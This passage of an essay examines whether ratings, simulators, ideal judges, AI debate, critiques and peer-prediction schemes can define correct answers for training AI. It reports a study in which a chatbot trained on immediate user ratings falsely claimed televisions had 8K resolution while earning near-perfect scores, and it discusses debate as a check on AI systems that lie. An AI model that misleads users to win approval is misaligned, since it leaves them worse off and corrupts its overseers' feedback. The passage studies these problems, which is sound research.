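The model trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect ratings but left users worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it incorrectly described two televisions as having 8K resolution, while the model trained on simulated outcomes correctly reported that none of the options had it. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurant and course advice.

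The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

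| Feedback used in training | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either model. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbot's replies were written in advance, but the products' features were fixed. The result is good evidence that people can give similar immediate ratings to advice of very different quality.

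### When the simulator is wrong

Hindsight simulation estimates correctness but doesn't define it. If a user wants a television with 8K resolution, her preference helps determine which advice is good, but not which televisions have 8K resolution. The simulator can also be wrong about that. Liang and colleagues report that their smaller simulator was less accurate and that the model trained with it gave users somewhat less utility.

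The expertise objection applies to the simulator as well as the rater. If one simulator predicts outcomes better than another, an outcome can't be correct merely because a simulator produced it. In the shop, anyone can check the simulator against the table of features. For the sea wall, the simulator would have to accurately predict how the concrete will age, which is what the council wanted to find out.

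Liang and colleagues answer part of this worry by pointing out that a simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them. That removes one incentive to mislead people, but it doesn't correct the mistakes. If the simulator overestimates how long a cheap concrete lasts, training will still favour answers that recommend it.

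The problem is clearer for forecasts, where even perfect training would only teach the model to repeat the simulator's probabilities. Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance that the world's population will exceed 10 billion in 2090, but it does so in 70% of the simulator's futures. A developer scores forecasts against many of these futures with the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% averages 0.21 and a forecast of 40% averages 0.30, so training favours 70%. If 40% is the right probability, the forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.33 in the real world, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

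Simulating a longer period reduces the maximum error from leaving out what happens after the simulation stops. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps can distort a comparison between two models' utility by at most γ^(N+1) · R/(1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward at each step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and R is 2, the limit is 18 with no steps of hindsight, about 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. But a longer simulation also gives the simulator more chances to make mistakes, and the formula doesn't limit those errors.

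### Approval after reflection

Another approach is to improve the judge. In a December 2014 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an artificial agent, Arthur, that works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, since Arthur can learn from the ratings he does give.

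Christiano proposed this as a way to direct an agent, not as a definition of correctness. He expected its failures to be milder than those of a machine given a goal. If Hugh rates carelessly one day, Arthur does careless work, but it doesn't pursue a mistaken goal against Hugh's wishes. The drawback is that Hugh's ability to recognise good decisions limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. In chess, for example, Arthur would reject a winning move if Hugh would still consider it a blunder after thinking about it for a long time.

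Christiano tells Hugh to rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. That expectation can be wrong, so his ratings are only evidence of which action is better. The size of the differences between ratings also matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it crosses. If Hugh gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour. Rating only which action is best omits how much is at stake, as recording only which forecast was closer did in the bag-of-balls example.

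Longer reflection may not bring Hugh closer to the truth either. Christiano worried that very long thought could change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he was living in a simulation. He was more comfortable with what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. That answer is easier to predict, but Hugh won't learn in that time how concrete behaves after 80 years in salt water.

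### Describing the ideal judge

An ideal judge's approval can define correctness only if the judge can be described without relying on correctness. If we replace Hugh with an ideal judge, the correct answer about the sea wall becomes the one this judge would approve. But if the ideal judge is someone who would get the answer right, the definition is circular, because it relies on the idea it is meant to define.

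Plato raised a related question in another dialogue, the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The philosopher Crispin Wright took up this contrast in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He argued that judgements can determine the facts in some area only if we can specify what makes someone a good judge, beyond saying that they have whatever it takes to be right. Colour may pass this test. We can call a thing red if it looks red to people with ordinary eyesight in daylight, and we can check their eyesight and the light without first settling which things are red.

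We can avoid circularity by describing the rater in terms of time and effort, for example as an engineer who has thought about the concrete for a month, but she can still be wrong. Adding conditions makes her more reliable, but none of them guarantees that she is right unless it already assumes the correct answer.

An ideal judge with complete information seems guaranteed to be right. If her information includes the condition of a wall in 80 years' time, she is certain to be right about whether it will still be standing, but only because she can see the outcome. The wall's condition then determines which answer is correct, and the judge only reports it. If she has only today's evidence, she can be wrong. Limiting her to "relevant" information doesn't help if a fact is relevant because it bears on which answer is correct, since that definition already assumes a standard of correctness.

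Another option is to define the ideal judge by how she reasons. This works for arithmetic, because we can list the rules and specify that she applies them without error. She will always reject the claim that 2,047 is prime. But the rules give the same result without her, so her judgment adds nothing.

The idea is more promising for probabilities. Perhaps a forecast for 2090 is right only because an ideally rational person would make it from today's evidence. This would also define a right answer for forecasts whose conditions are never met. But the rules of probability that require a person's beliefs to be consistent don't determine which beliefs she should start with. Two consistent forecasters could give 40% and 70% because they began with different views about how quickly birth rates change. A defender of the idea must either accept both forecasts as correct or say which starting view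 is reasonable, and the second is hard to do without relying on how the world has behaved.

The judge is most usefully described as someone whose earlier forecasts scored well, which anyone can check without knowing the answer to the present question. But such a judge is only likely to be right, so her approval is evidence that an answer is correct and does not define correctness.

The judge can therefore be described without circularity. But in the examples of the concrete and the population forecast, any such description leaves either a judge who can be wrong or one who adds nothing to an independent standard. Questions about people's own responses, such as whether an explanation is clear to its readers, are different for the same reason that colour is.

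### Debate and written critiques

A real judge may do better with help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a person who knows less than they do. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong.

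The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. A Google DeepMind study from the same year found that debate helped AI judges more than consultancy did. When the debaters had no text that the judge lacked, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

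Khan's judges could check quotations from a text. No equivalent text exists for a debate about the population in 2090, and both sides can quote accurate past statistics while disagreeing about what follows from them.

Later studies used harder subjects and found smaller gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose more with consultancy (20.0%) than with debate (9.9%).

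*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that the benefit of debate depends on who is judging. In one test, AI judges' accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after a debate, though this drop could be due to chance. After consultancy, it fell from 84% to 77%. In another test, some AI judges started with well-founded beliefs and others with mistaken ones. Debate raised the first group's accuracy from 91% to 93% and lowered the second group's from 13% to 8%. Consultancy lowered the first group's accuracy from 92% to 75% and raised the second group's from 11% to 21%.

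One explanation is that a debate always includes a speaker who supports what the judge already believes, while a single adviser sometimes argues against it. Some AI models did correct both kinds of starting belief after a debate. But a developer who replaces human judges with cheaper AI ones can't assume that debate will help the AI judges as it helped people.

In a written critique, which needs no opponent, a model lists the problems in an answer for the rater to read before giving a verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by people 63% of the time, and it found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless. It also reported some bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these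 and caught about as many real bugs as it did alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reported gains when raters had a model's help, although a retrieval system contributed to them.

All these studies used questions with known answers, or bugs that somebody could confirm. If the judge's verdict after a debate defined correctness, every verdict would be correct, and an accuracy of 70.1% would be impossible. Debate and critiques are ways to improve the judge's estimate of the correct answer. For questions that nobody can check, a developer has to assume that they help as they did in these studies. That assumption is reasonable if the debaters can expose an arithmetic slip or a missing cause. It is weaker if the judge, the debaters and the critic all learned the same mistaken theory of how concrete ages, because none of them would challenge it.

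### Paying people to predict one another

The methods so far assume that raters report what they think. A rater might instead give a quick or flattering answer, and nobody could detect this without an outcome to check the answer against. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed a payment scheme for this situation. Their peer-prediction method uses each rater's report to predict another rater's report, then scores that prediction to set the first rater's payment.

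Their numerical example concerns products, but it works equally well for technical reports. Suppose half of all reports on sea walls are sound. A sound report makes a favourable impression on 85% of reviewers, and an unsound one on 45%. Ann reads a report and gets an unfavourable impression. The report is now less likely to be sound, but there is still about a 54% chance that a second reviewer, Ben, will like it. If the organiser paid Ann for agreeing with Ben, she would earn more on average by saying she liked it.

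The organiser instead uses Ann's report to calculate the chance that Ben will report a favourable impression. The organiser then scores Ann by applying the logarithmic rule to this prediction and Ben's actual report, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Ann reports | Predicted chance that Ben is favourable | Her score if he is favourable | Her score if he is unfavourable | Her expected score |
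|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable (honest) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Favourable (false) | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

The last column uses what Ann actually believes, which is that Ben has a 54% chance of being favourable. She does better by being honest because a false report makes the organiser too confident about Ben. She doesn't have to do the calculation herself if she trusts the organiser to do it properly.

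The scheme depends on several assumptions, the most important being that Ann expects Ben to be honest. She and the organiser must also agree on how common sound reports are and how often sound and unsound reports make a good impression. Her impression must change the probability that Ben's is good, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. Finally, she must care about her expected score and have no larger interest in the verdict, such as a job with the concrete supplier.

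Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others tell the truth. But there are other equilibria. If every reviewer always reports a favourable impression, each gets −0.34 every time, compared with an average of about −0.63 when everyone is honest. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude for higher payments.

Even when the scheme works perfectly, it rewards Ann for reporting her impression honestly, whether or not it is accurate. The payments depend only on how impressions are distributed, so they would be the same if 85% of reviewers liked well-written reports and 45% liked badly written ones, even though nobody had judged whether the concrete will last. Peer prediction could give a more honest record of preferences both to someone who lets them define correctness and to someone who uses them as evidence, but the second person would still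 have to show that reviewers' impressions indicate sound engineering.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) apply a similar method to forecasting in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and well informed should try to work out the true answer, because she expects their median to be close to it.

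Rewarding answers that match other people's answers resembles a newspaper contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Such a contest can reward guesses about other people's guesses. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all give the same number, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone, so any of the three numbers could win.

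The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that Anna always works hard and that the others know it. If everyone also expects careful work to lead to the same number, Bob and Charlie have to do the work to match her. The method therefore needs people with strong track records. It also needs large teams, because otherwise a forecaster who finds unusual information would ignore that information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%, so she can safely use it.

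In the first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten questions that would soon have answers, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices on 30 June 2021. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received prizes at random. On the main measure of error (lower is better), the median was −0.53 for the group scored by outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored against the panel and −0.34 for the controls. On a secondary measure that used the whole range of each forecast, the group scored by outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against the panel.

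Reciprocal scoring worked almost as well as scoring by outcomes, at least for short-term questions and when forecasters had a reliable panel to predict. The superforecasters scored −0.87, better than either group. The researchers could make these comparisons only because the questions had outcomes.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The second experiment concerned questions with no observable answer. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The difference between the two forecasts was the policy's estimated effect. The researchers specified immediate adoption because governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are already high. A forecaster who believes that masks save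 lives could therefore predict more deaths "if there is a mask mandate", which would make masks look harmful.

The teams worked separately but ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings. There was weaker support for the policy they ranked highest, a three-week stay-at-home order, though the order they considered was stricter than most real ones. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something that differed from their exact belief, by about 15% on average.

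The forecasts of total deaths could later be checked against outcomes, and the forecasts were much too low. The median across both teams was 280,000 for 2020, when the country reported just under 379,000 deaths. For 2021 the median was 110,212, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. If other skilled forecasters' judgements defined correctness, 110,212 would have counted as correct.

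Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that all the forecasters share, just as adding voters doesn't correct a misconception they all hold. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the true value. Suppose everyone's information is 200,000 deaths too low. Every forecast then falls by 200,000, but the distances between forecasts stay the same, and so does everyone's score. A forecaster who noticed the mistake would expect to lose money by correcting it, unless she thought the other team would correct it too.

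In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using such methods to supplement accuracy scores for long-range questions. The COVID-19 forecasts show why accuracy scores are still needed. Reported deaths passed the median forecast for 2020 before the year ended, so the forecasters could see they had been too optimistic in time to reconsider their forecasts for 2021. They had no comparable check on their estimates of what each policy would have done.
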